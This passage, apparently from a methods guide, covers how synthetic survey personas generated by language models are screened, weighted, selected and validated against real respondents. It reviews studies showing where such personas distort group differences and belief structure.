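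*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* applied both filters to 40 million descriptions from four public collections. Removing texts with a word overlap above about 0.9 left 4.2 million, and then removing those with an embedding similarity above 0.9 left about a million. About three-quarters of the descriptions that passed the first filter were therefore near-duplicates in meaning. In *PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a pool of profiles for research on hate speech, the same similarity threshold removed only 15.7% of 305,616 profiles. That program reads the profiles in order and keeps each one only if it is not too similar to any it has already kept. The order therefore affects which profiles survive, so it is best to shuffle them first.

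Deleting near-duplicates can skew a pool that matches the population. Suppose a pool correctly contains 100 farmers and 900 other people, but the model's descriptions of farmers are more alike, so 40 of the farmers and 90 of the others are near-duplicates. Deleting them lowers the farmers' share from 10% to 6.9%. The groups that the model stereotypes most will tend to lose the largest share of their profiles. As with contradictions, rewriting the prose and keeping the structured attributes avoids this loss.

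### Filling quotas

Once the pool has passed these checks, researchers can use quotas to choose the final set. A quota is a fixed number of people for each combination of attributes. If a combination makes up a share s of the population and the final set needs n people, its quota is s × n, rounded to a whole number. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports quotas by age group, gender and household stage that differed from the exact targets by an average of 0.26 people per combination and never by more than 0.53, which is little more than rounding error.

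Quotas on demographic attributes are worth some effort. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated answers tended to be less accurate for groups whose profiles differed more from the real group in other attributes, such as education or income. The correlation was 0.63, but only 0.32 when calculated from ranks, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the correlation.

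Within each quota, profiles should be chosen at random, because choosing the "best" ones would reintroduce the judge's idea of a typical person. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes software that selects life stories for simulated surveys, where each narrator's age, sex and other attributes are known only as a model's probability estimates. One of its methods ranks the stories by how probably they fit the requested group and takes those at the top. This could easily favor stereotypes, since a story that a model confidently identifies as a young woman's may well be full of conventional signs of being a young woman. Drawing at random from all stories above a moderate probability threshold would be safer, though a few would then come from the wrong group.

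### Weighting

Weighting keeps every profile but counts some more than others. If the reference data give the number of people in every cell, the weight of each profile in a cell is that cell's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. If the data give only totals for each attribute, a method called raking can adjust the weights to match the totals for sex, then age, then region. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the program repeats the cycle until all the totals fit.

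Song and Hong tried both raking and weighting by cell on the Korean profiles. Raking reduced the distance from the April 2026 register from 1.81 to 0.73 points, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Weighting by cell reduced it to zero by construction, with weights between 0.87 and 1.24. But when they used single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 cells contained no profiles to weight.

The invented town from the first section shows the limits of raking. One of its pools had the right number of nurses and the right number of men, but all 100 nurses were women. Raking would leave every weight at 1 because the totals already match. Weighting by cell would also fail because the pool has no male nurses to weight more heavily, so the only remedy is to generate some.

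Large differences in weight also make a pool less informative. Its effective size is

(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each profile. If half of 100 profiles have a weight of 1.9 and half have a weight of 0.1, the pool gives estimates about as precise as 55 equally weighted profiles would.

### Selecting profiles by their answers

Demographic quotas don't guarantee a realistic mix of personalities. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, therefore selected profiles by the answers a model gave to a personality questionnaire while playing each one. They started with over 160,000 profiles that a model had written from real people's blogs and posts on Reddit and Twitter. For each profile, they divided how common its answers were among a million real people by how common they were in the pool, and kept the 70% with the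 highest ratios. This favours kinds of people who are underrepresented in the pool. They then used optimal transport, which minimises total mismatch, to match the remaining profiles to real answer sheets, and drew 5,000 profiles at random, giving closer matches a higher chance.

On the questionnaire used for the selection, the selected profiles had an average error 29% lower than 5,000 profiles drawn at random from the same pool. On three other questionnaires, their error was only 5% lower, while the random draw itself beat the best public collection by 29%. Starting from text by real people evidently helps more than the elaborate selection, unless the final use resembles the questionnaire used for the selection.

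### Selecting for spread

Sometimes the aim is to include every kind of person, however rare. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that generate such sets. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. Each candidate program generated 25 people for a topic, such as attitudes to a new technology. A model then answered a questionnaire as each person, and the answers placed that person at a point in the space of possible answers.

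Six measures gave higher scores to programs whose people were widely spread. The most intuitive is coverage, the share of the space that lies close to at least one person. Others include the distance between people and the size of the largest empty region. Using several measures prevents a program from scoring well with a few extreme people and nobody in the middle.

The table compares the best program with three alternatives. The first two columns give coverage on ten topics AlphaEvolve had not used. Coverage is harder to achieve in the larger set because each person counts for a smaller area. The last column gives the share of the range of personality scores among 1,000 real people that was covered by 100 generated people.

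| Source of the people | Coverage, 25 people | Coverage, 100 people | Real range covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best program from AlphaEvolve | 82% | 59% | 63% |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for diversity | 65% | 52% | 54% |
| Random American Nemotron profiles | 73% | 31% | 52% |
| A name and nothing else | 44% | 23% | 28% |

The program's people also matched the distribution of real personality scores more closely than the Nemotron profiles did, although the program aimed for spread, not a match. This makes sense if the other pools were too narrow, because more spread would then bring a pool closer to the real distribution. Too much spread would make a pool unrealistic again, with as many extreme people as ordinary ones.

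The spread in people's answers may be partly superficial. In the examples that Paglieri and colleagues print, the profiles state the person's position as a number. An unemployed electrician, for instance, scores 0.91 for feeling threatened by advanced AI, and his profile is about little else. A model given this number can easily choose the right answer, but the profile would be of little use on another topic. However, the researchers also found differences outside questionnaires. After a simulated car crash, people from the other sources tended to stay polite and cooperative, while some from the new program shouted and threatened to sue.

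Searching for unusual people also risks producing impossible ones. Three model judges rated between 93% and 99% of 1,000 profiles as realistic, and one of the few they rejected was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager. That combination is unusual but not contradictory, so some of the rejections may be mistakes. A set selected for spread still needs the earlier checks, applied with particular care to avoid removing the unusual people it is meant to include.

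### Matching the population or covering its range

Which aim to choose depends on whether the result is a proportion or a list of problems. A set used to estimate how many people would vote for a policy has to match the population, by quotas or weights, while a set used to find out how an app could fail has to cover the range of people. If 1% of users have a need that the app doesn't meet, a random set of 100 people who match the population has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of those users.

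| Use | Suitable final set |
|---|---|
| Estimating opinions or behaviour | Matches the population on every attribute that affects the answers |
| Looking for failures in a product or AI system | Covers the range, including rare people |
| Testing whether software treats groups differently | Equal numbers from each group, with other attributes kept the same |
| Collecting ideas for a design | Covers the range of needs; demographic shares matter little |

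Bae similarly considers the Korean profiles suitable for testing software and trying out prompts, but not for estimating Korean opinions or the number of women in an occupation. Choosing profiles for training data is harder, because a model may learn both what is possible and what is common. A model trained on equal numbers of every kind of person learns the wrong frequencies, while one trained on a set that matches the population may have too few examples of rare kinds of people to learn from.

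Paglieri and colleagues argue that a set covering the whole range can later be resampled to match any population. This works only if the set contains enough ordinary people. If half of its 100 people are of kinds that make up only 5% of the population, the weights are 1.9 for the ordinary people and 0.1 for the rest, as in the earlier example, and estimates from the set are only as precise as those from an unweighted set of about 55. A project that needs to both estimate and search for failures will usually do better with two separate sets.

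## Testing the chosen profiles against real people

A model can give stereotyped answers even from a faultless profile. The earlier checks cover only what a profile contains, but most survey questions are about things the profile leaves out. Suppose a profile describes a Black Republican accountant in Georgia, without contradictions or clichés, and doesn't mention police funding. If a survey question is about police funding, the model has to infer her answer and may base it on her race or party alone. In the formula from the first section, screening and quotas can correct P(B), the mix of people, but not P(V | B), how each kind of person answers.

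To check P(V | B), someone has to ask the profiles and real members of the same groups the same questions.

### What to compare

The table shows invented answers to a yes-or-no question from two groups of equal size.

| | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support in group A | 55% | 90% |
| Support in group B | 45% | 10% |
| Support overall | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 80 points |
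| Share of each group that disagrees with its majority | 45% | 10% |

Each group's average is off by 35 points, the gap between the groups is eight times too large, and most of the disagreement within each group has disappeared. Comparing only the overall figures would miss these errors, because those figures match perfectly. For answers on a scale, the spread within a group needs its own measure, such as the standard deviation, because a group in which everyone answers 3 out of 5 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5.

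Part of any difference between synthetic and real answers is chance, because the real answers come from a sample. If half of a group would give a certain answer, a random sample of n members misses the true share by about 0.8 × √(0.25 ÷ n) on average. That is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 people but 5.6 for 50, so a synthetic group that differs by 6 points from 50 real people may be accurate. The gap between two groups is even less certain. With 200 real people in each, its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

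The test questions should resemble the ones the profiles will face. Some should be new, because a model may have learned the published results of a famous survey, and matching those results would then reveal little about its answers to other questions. Success with a questionnaire also doesn't show that the same profiles will work for free text. *DOCKET* (2026), a test in which models write public comments on proposed US regulations, reports that telling a model whom to speak for changed its comments very little. The paper suggests that personas may have more effect in surveys, where the model has seen more realistic answers from the groups it is asked to represent.

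### The Pew Research Center study

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a comparison between synthetic respondents and the panel of Americans who answer its surveys. According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), Pew gave a language model each panellist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Researchers call a synthetic respondent modelled on one real person a digital twin.

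This design rules out some common causes of error. Each twin corresponds to a real panellist, so the mix of people is right. The model also had information about each person's actual opinions, which an invented profile can't supply. The remaining errors must come mainly from how the model answers.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the synthetic surveys still estimated public opinion poorly, especially for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

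A nearly unanimous answer is as misleading as an exaggerated gap, because it leaves out the people in a group who disagree. Suppose a health service asks 500 synthetic pensioners whether they can book appointments online, and 495 say no. The service may then close its website to save money, even though many real pensioners use it.

### Overall figures and group figures

Verasight, an American survey company, has run several similar tests. The most elaborate, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models of about 15,000 real interviews to add attributes such as party and 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to choose each possible answer to 16 questions. The table shows the average gap between the results and the real percentages.

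| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

The overall figure looks better because errors in opposite directions cancel. The model put both parties too close to an even split, so its Democrats were not left-wing enough and its Republicans not right-wing enough. Suppose 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans support a policy, and the model's figures are 24% and 76%. Each party's figure is 14 points off, but if the parties are the same size, the model's overall figure is 50%, which is exactly right.

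Chance explains little of the error. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 from the real interviews to measure how much an ordinary poll would err by chance. The synthetic results were nearly that accurate only on the most familiar questions, with errors of 1.8 points for voting intentions in congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of President Trump. The error was 12.8 points for a question about awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which the model's training data did not cover. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample repeats the model's mistakes.

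Verasight's simpler tests show the same pattern. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, describe an earlier test whose overall results for familiar political questions were within 4 points of the real ones. But the error averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. In their own test, they gave GPT-5.2 the profiles of 2,000 real adults, along with 52 single-choice questions. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

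The model did worst on questions that allowed several answers. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30% of real people had ticked. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from bad results for synthetic ones, but it has published the good results too.

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that the models they tested did substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This contradicts some supporters' suggestion that synthetic respondents would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Simulated answers for people like the accountant in the earlier example therefore most need checking against those of real people.

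### Whether the group labels help at all

The simplest prediction is that every group gives the survey's average answer. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with this prediction, using ten surveys from the United States and Canada on topics including health, crime, politics and technology. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. Their group-specific answers were less accurate than the survey average. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities, and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, than for other people.

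A model's predictions can be less accurate than using the overall average for every group, even if they contain a good deal of information about the groups. Suppose that support for a policy is 40%, 50% and 60% in three groups of equal size.

| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Survey average for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Right order, gaps too small | 45% | 50% | 55% | 3.3 |
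| Right order, gaps too large | 25% | 50% | 75% | 10.0 |
| Right gaps, wrong groups | 60% | 50% | 40% | 13.3 |

If a model gets the overall average right and puts the groups in the correct order, it is more accurate than the survey average unless its gaps between groups are more than twice the real ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody knows the survey average before running the survey. But it shows that even with group labels, these models' answers were no better than a prediction made without them.

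da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured the different faults separately. They took four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political views, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 narrow groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Several models then answered as each group.

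The researchers calculated the distance between the answers of every pair of groups, first for the real people and then for the simulated ones. The adaptability ratio is

A = median distance between simulated groups ÷ median distance between real groups.

The model makes the groups too similar if A is below 1 and too different if A is above 1. For Mixtral on happiness, A was 0.033 ÷ 0.115, or 0.29. Another measure, structure, is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is close to 1 if the groups that resemble each other in reality also do so in the simulation.

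Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of answering, the median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but the median score for structure was only 0.06. The models came fairly close to the average person but hardly ever identified which groups differ. In 157 of the combinations, the survey average was at least as accurate as the model. Training models on the values of one country did not help much. Models trained on Mexican data moved closer to the average Mexican answer but didn't represent the differences among Mexicans any better.

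Some of the low structure scores are probably due to chance, because the groups are so narrow that each contains few real people. Ratto worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent, but they come from different surveys.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others compression

Pew found the differences between groups too large, Verasight found the differences between parties too small, and Ratto found both faults, depending on the topic. These results can all be correct because they depend on how the model answers, what the questions are about and which differences the researchers count.

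A model that gives one answer per person often gives the answer it assigns the highest probability. This can remove nearly all disagreement within groups, while exaggerating some differences between groups and erasing others. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. If the model gives every member their group's more common answer, support becomes 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 100. If support is instead 80% and 60%, both become 100% and the gap disappears.

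Asking for probabilities can have the opposite effect, making a group look too divided. Morris and colleagues had the model estimate percentages for each person. If its estimates are cautious, such as a 60% chance of agreeing for every Republican, the party looks divided. Cautious estimates can't be the full explanation, because the model did not make Black voters or college graduates look too divided. Still, da Silva and colleagues found that the measured difference between groups depended on whether they used the model's probabilities or had it write full answers. They recommend comparing models only when they are tested with the same method.

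How accurately models reproduce differences between groups also depends on the survey question. When da Silva and colleagues tested models without extra training, the models made groups too similar in every result for happiness and political views. They exaggerated differences only for religious attendance and social trust. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin.

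Which gaps a study counts can also bias its result. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only pairs of groups that really differed by at least 5 points. This makes sense for testing whether a model reproduces real differences, but it leaves out every case where the model invents a difference between groups that agree. A study that also counted those cases would find more exaggeration.

Finally, different models make different errors. Aiello (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, had models decide which simulated Americans would be connected to one another. Some models separated Democrats from Republicans more than real people report, while others mainly gave everyone too few Republican contacts. Anyone who tests a set of profiles should therefore report the gaps question by question, because a gap twice the real size and another half the real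 size can average out to something that looks acceptable.

### Whether answers follow the label or the person

Even a gap of the right size between the parties doesn't prove that the model represents individuals. A model can reproduce that gap by giving every Republican the typical Republican answer, without using anything else in the profiles.

Wang, Shan and Ku devised a test for this using two surveys. From a Pew survey they took 1,000 panellists and 63 questions on economic inequality, and from the other they took 1,513 participants and 27 questions on national identity. For each person, eleven open models received eight earlier answers and a demographic profile of 15 fields. Three commercial models received the same information for the Pew panellists. The profile was the person's own in one version and a randomly chosen participant's in another.

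The researchers then sorted the answers from the swapped profiles in two ways, by the person's real group and by the group label in the prompt. For example, if a Democrat's earlier answers appear with a Republican's profile and the model's new answers look Republican, the model has followed the label. The differences between groups came mainly from the labels.

They also tested the open models with a census record or a Nemotron persona in place of a person's real record. Either substitute preserved most of the improvement in estimates of overall opinion, but comparisons between groups improved only with the person's own record. A generated profile may therefore be good enough for estimating what the whole public thinks, but not how two groups differ.

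A user can run the same test on a finished set of profiles by swapping the demographic fields between them and leaving each person's stated opinions in place. If the answers change to match the new demographics, the stated opinions are having little effect, and polishing the prose further is unlikely to help.

### Beliefs that fit together too well

Real people combine opinions in untidy ways. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared constraint in the answers of 28 models and of real participants in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, across 52 questions.

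One of their measures is the share of all the variation in answers that lies along a single dimension, such as left to right. If every pair of k questions had the same correlation r, this share would be

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k.

With 52 questions, the main dimension explains about 12% of the variance in answers if the average correlation between questions is 0.1, and about 31% if it is 0.3. In the second case, someone who knew a person's position on that dimension could guess many more of their answers.

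The synthetic respondents showed substantially more constraint than the real ones. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for the demographic traits in the profiles, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so those traits accounted for much of the excess. The models also overstated the main dimension and missed weaker patterns. Such a simulated public has too few people who, for example, want both lower taxes and more lenient drug laws.

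Consistency in a profile is therefore good only up to a point. Each time a judge rejects a profile because it mistakes an unusual mix of opinions for a contradiction, the constraint increases. Kang and colleagues got closer to real survey answers by removing inconsistencies, but their critic checked only for factual conflicts and incoherent text.

The human test can reveal the problem if each real person answers several questions. The user calculates the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, once for the real people and once for the synthetic respondents. If the synthetic correlations are generally stronger, possible causes include the instructions to the judge and putting several people in one request, which strengthened correlations in Robinson's experiments.

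### Results that repeat themselves

Researchers often repeat a simulated survey to see whether the result holds. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research network's blog, summarises a discussion paper in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested how useful this check is. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruited three samples of real people for comparison.

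The table shows how often the results passed a test of agreement between waves.

| Source of the answers | Share that passed |
|---|---:|
| Many respondents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied profiles first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best method gave results almost as repeatable as those from real people. But the average agreement with real people stayed below 0.50 for nearly all the synthetic samples, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability. A stable stereotype would produce this pattern, because a model that always overestimates how many young women buy vegan burgers gives repeatable but inaccurate answers.

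Repetition is still useful for finding results that are too unstable to trust. Kennedy and colleagues changed only the order in which they gave models the facts about each respondent, and overall estimates of public opinion could move by 10 points or more. A user should therefore shuffle the order of the fields and repeat the survey before comparing it with real answers. If the estimates move by more than the differences the study is meant to find, there is little point in paying for a human test.

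### The case for synthetic respondents

Argyle and colleagues were the first to argue that a model's bias is a large set of associations between kinds of people and opinions rather than one general slant, so a detailed backstory should make the model answer as people with that background would. *Synthetic respondents*, an overview of such studies, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real votes in three US elections.

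That is impressive, but votes are among the easiest things to predict, since the backstories included party and ideology. The method failed for independents, whose votes can't be inferred from party alone. The Verasight study's results on Trump's approval and congressional elections are also impressive, but those answers are easy to predict too. Morris and colleagues note that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in them.

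Later supporters rely on more information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a skeptical paper, describes a project that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85% means that the twin matches 68% of them. The correction is reasonable because no twin can be expected to predict answers that the person would change. But the score measures accuracy for individuals and doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on particular groups.

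Companies that sell synthetic respondents make broader claims. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 1 to 3 for panels recruited by random sampling and 5 to 6 for online panels that people join themselves. StatSocial recommends its digital twins for testing advertisements, validating products and forecasting. The Verasight results show that a low average error can hide much larger errors within groups.

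Claims in published research have a similar weakness. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups. Of these, 29% reached a positive conclusion and 31% a negative one. Among the positive papers, 30% neither compared several demographic categories nor examined the groups within one, so they could not have found the errors that Pew and Verasight report.

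The best-supported uses are those where real people answer later anyway, because an early error does little harm if the real survey corrects it. In *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, Sarstedt and his co-authors (2024) see particular promise in the early stages of market research. *Synthetic respondents* lists trying out a questionnaire, comparing question wordings and forming hypotheses about groups. Morris and Leff accept pilot tests on well-known political topics when nobody needs figures for subgroups.

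Even a pilot test with synthetic respondents can miss problems in a questionnaire. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini almost never chose "don't know" when asked about zoning rules. One of the main reasons to pilot a questionnaire is to find questions that people can't answer, and a synthetic respondent that always gives an opinion won't reveal them.

### What to record

Readers can judge a set of profiles only if they know how its makers chose it. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used such profiles. Only 35% of the studies discussed whether the profiles were representative. In 43%, the target was an unspecified general population, so readers could not tell which reference data would be appropriate.

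Their checklist has six parts. It asks for:

- the task the profiles are for
- the population they represent, and the attributes used
- the source of the data and the method of construction
- evidence that the people and the situation resemble real ones
- the code and the complete set of profiles
- the limits of the results, along with funding and the researchers' own backgrounds

The checklist covers how profiles were made but has no entry for discarded ones. A screening record adds this information. The examples in the table are invented.

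| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Each reason for rejection, in the words the judge received | "Two statements that cannot both be true of one person" |
| Thresholds | Each limit and the reason for it | No more than 5% of real self-descriptions from any group may fail |
| Judge model | Name, version, date, settings and full prompt | Temperature 0; the judge sees the fields and the prose |
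| Rejections by group | Profiles generated and rejected at each step | Female nurses: 25 of 176 rejected; male nurses: 9 of 24 |
| Reference data | Source, date and population | 2024 census survey, adults only |
| Human test | Questions, dates, people per group, and errors in averages, gaps and spread | 20 questions, 400 people per group |

In the example, the screen rejected 14% of the female nurses and 38% of the male ones. With only 24 male nurses, chance could explain part of the difference, so somebody should read the nine rejected male profiles.

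The record should include the prompt because small changes to it can alter whose standards the judge applies. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models as judges on subjective tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Giving the judge a demographic profile moved its ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. Telling the judge to "rate this as a Black woman would" may therefore make its ratings less like a Black woman's than they would be without the instruction.

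Batzner and colleagues recommend publishing the complete set of profiles instead of a few examples. This is good advice for profiles of invented people, but profiles based on real survey participants can expose those participants. In the Pew data that Wang, Shan and Ku used, four demographic fields singled out 0.1% of the participants, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%. Makers of such profiles can publish the screening record and group totals while keeping the individual records private.

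The record should also name the model that answered the questions in the human test. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a set of profiles that passed with one model needs a new human test before anyone uses it with another.
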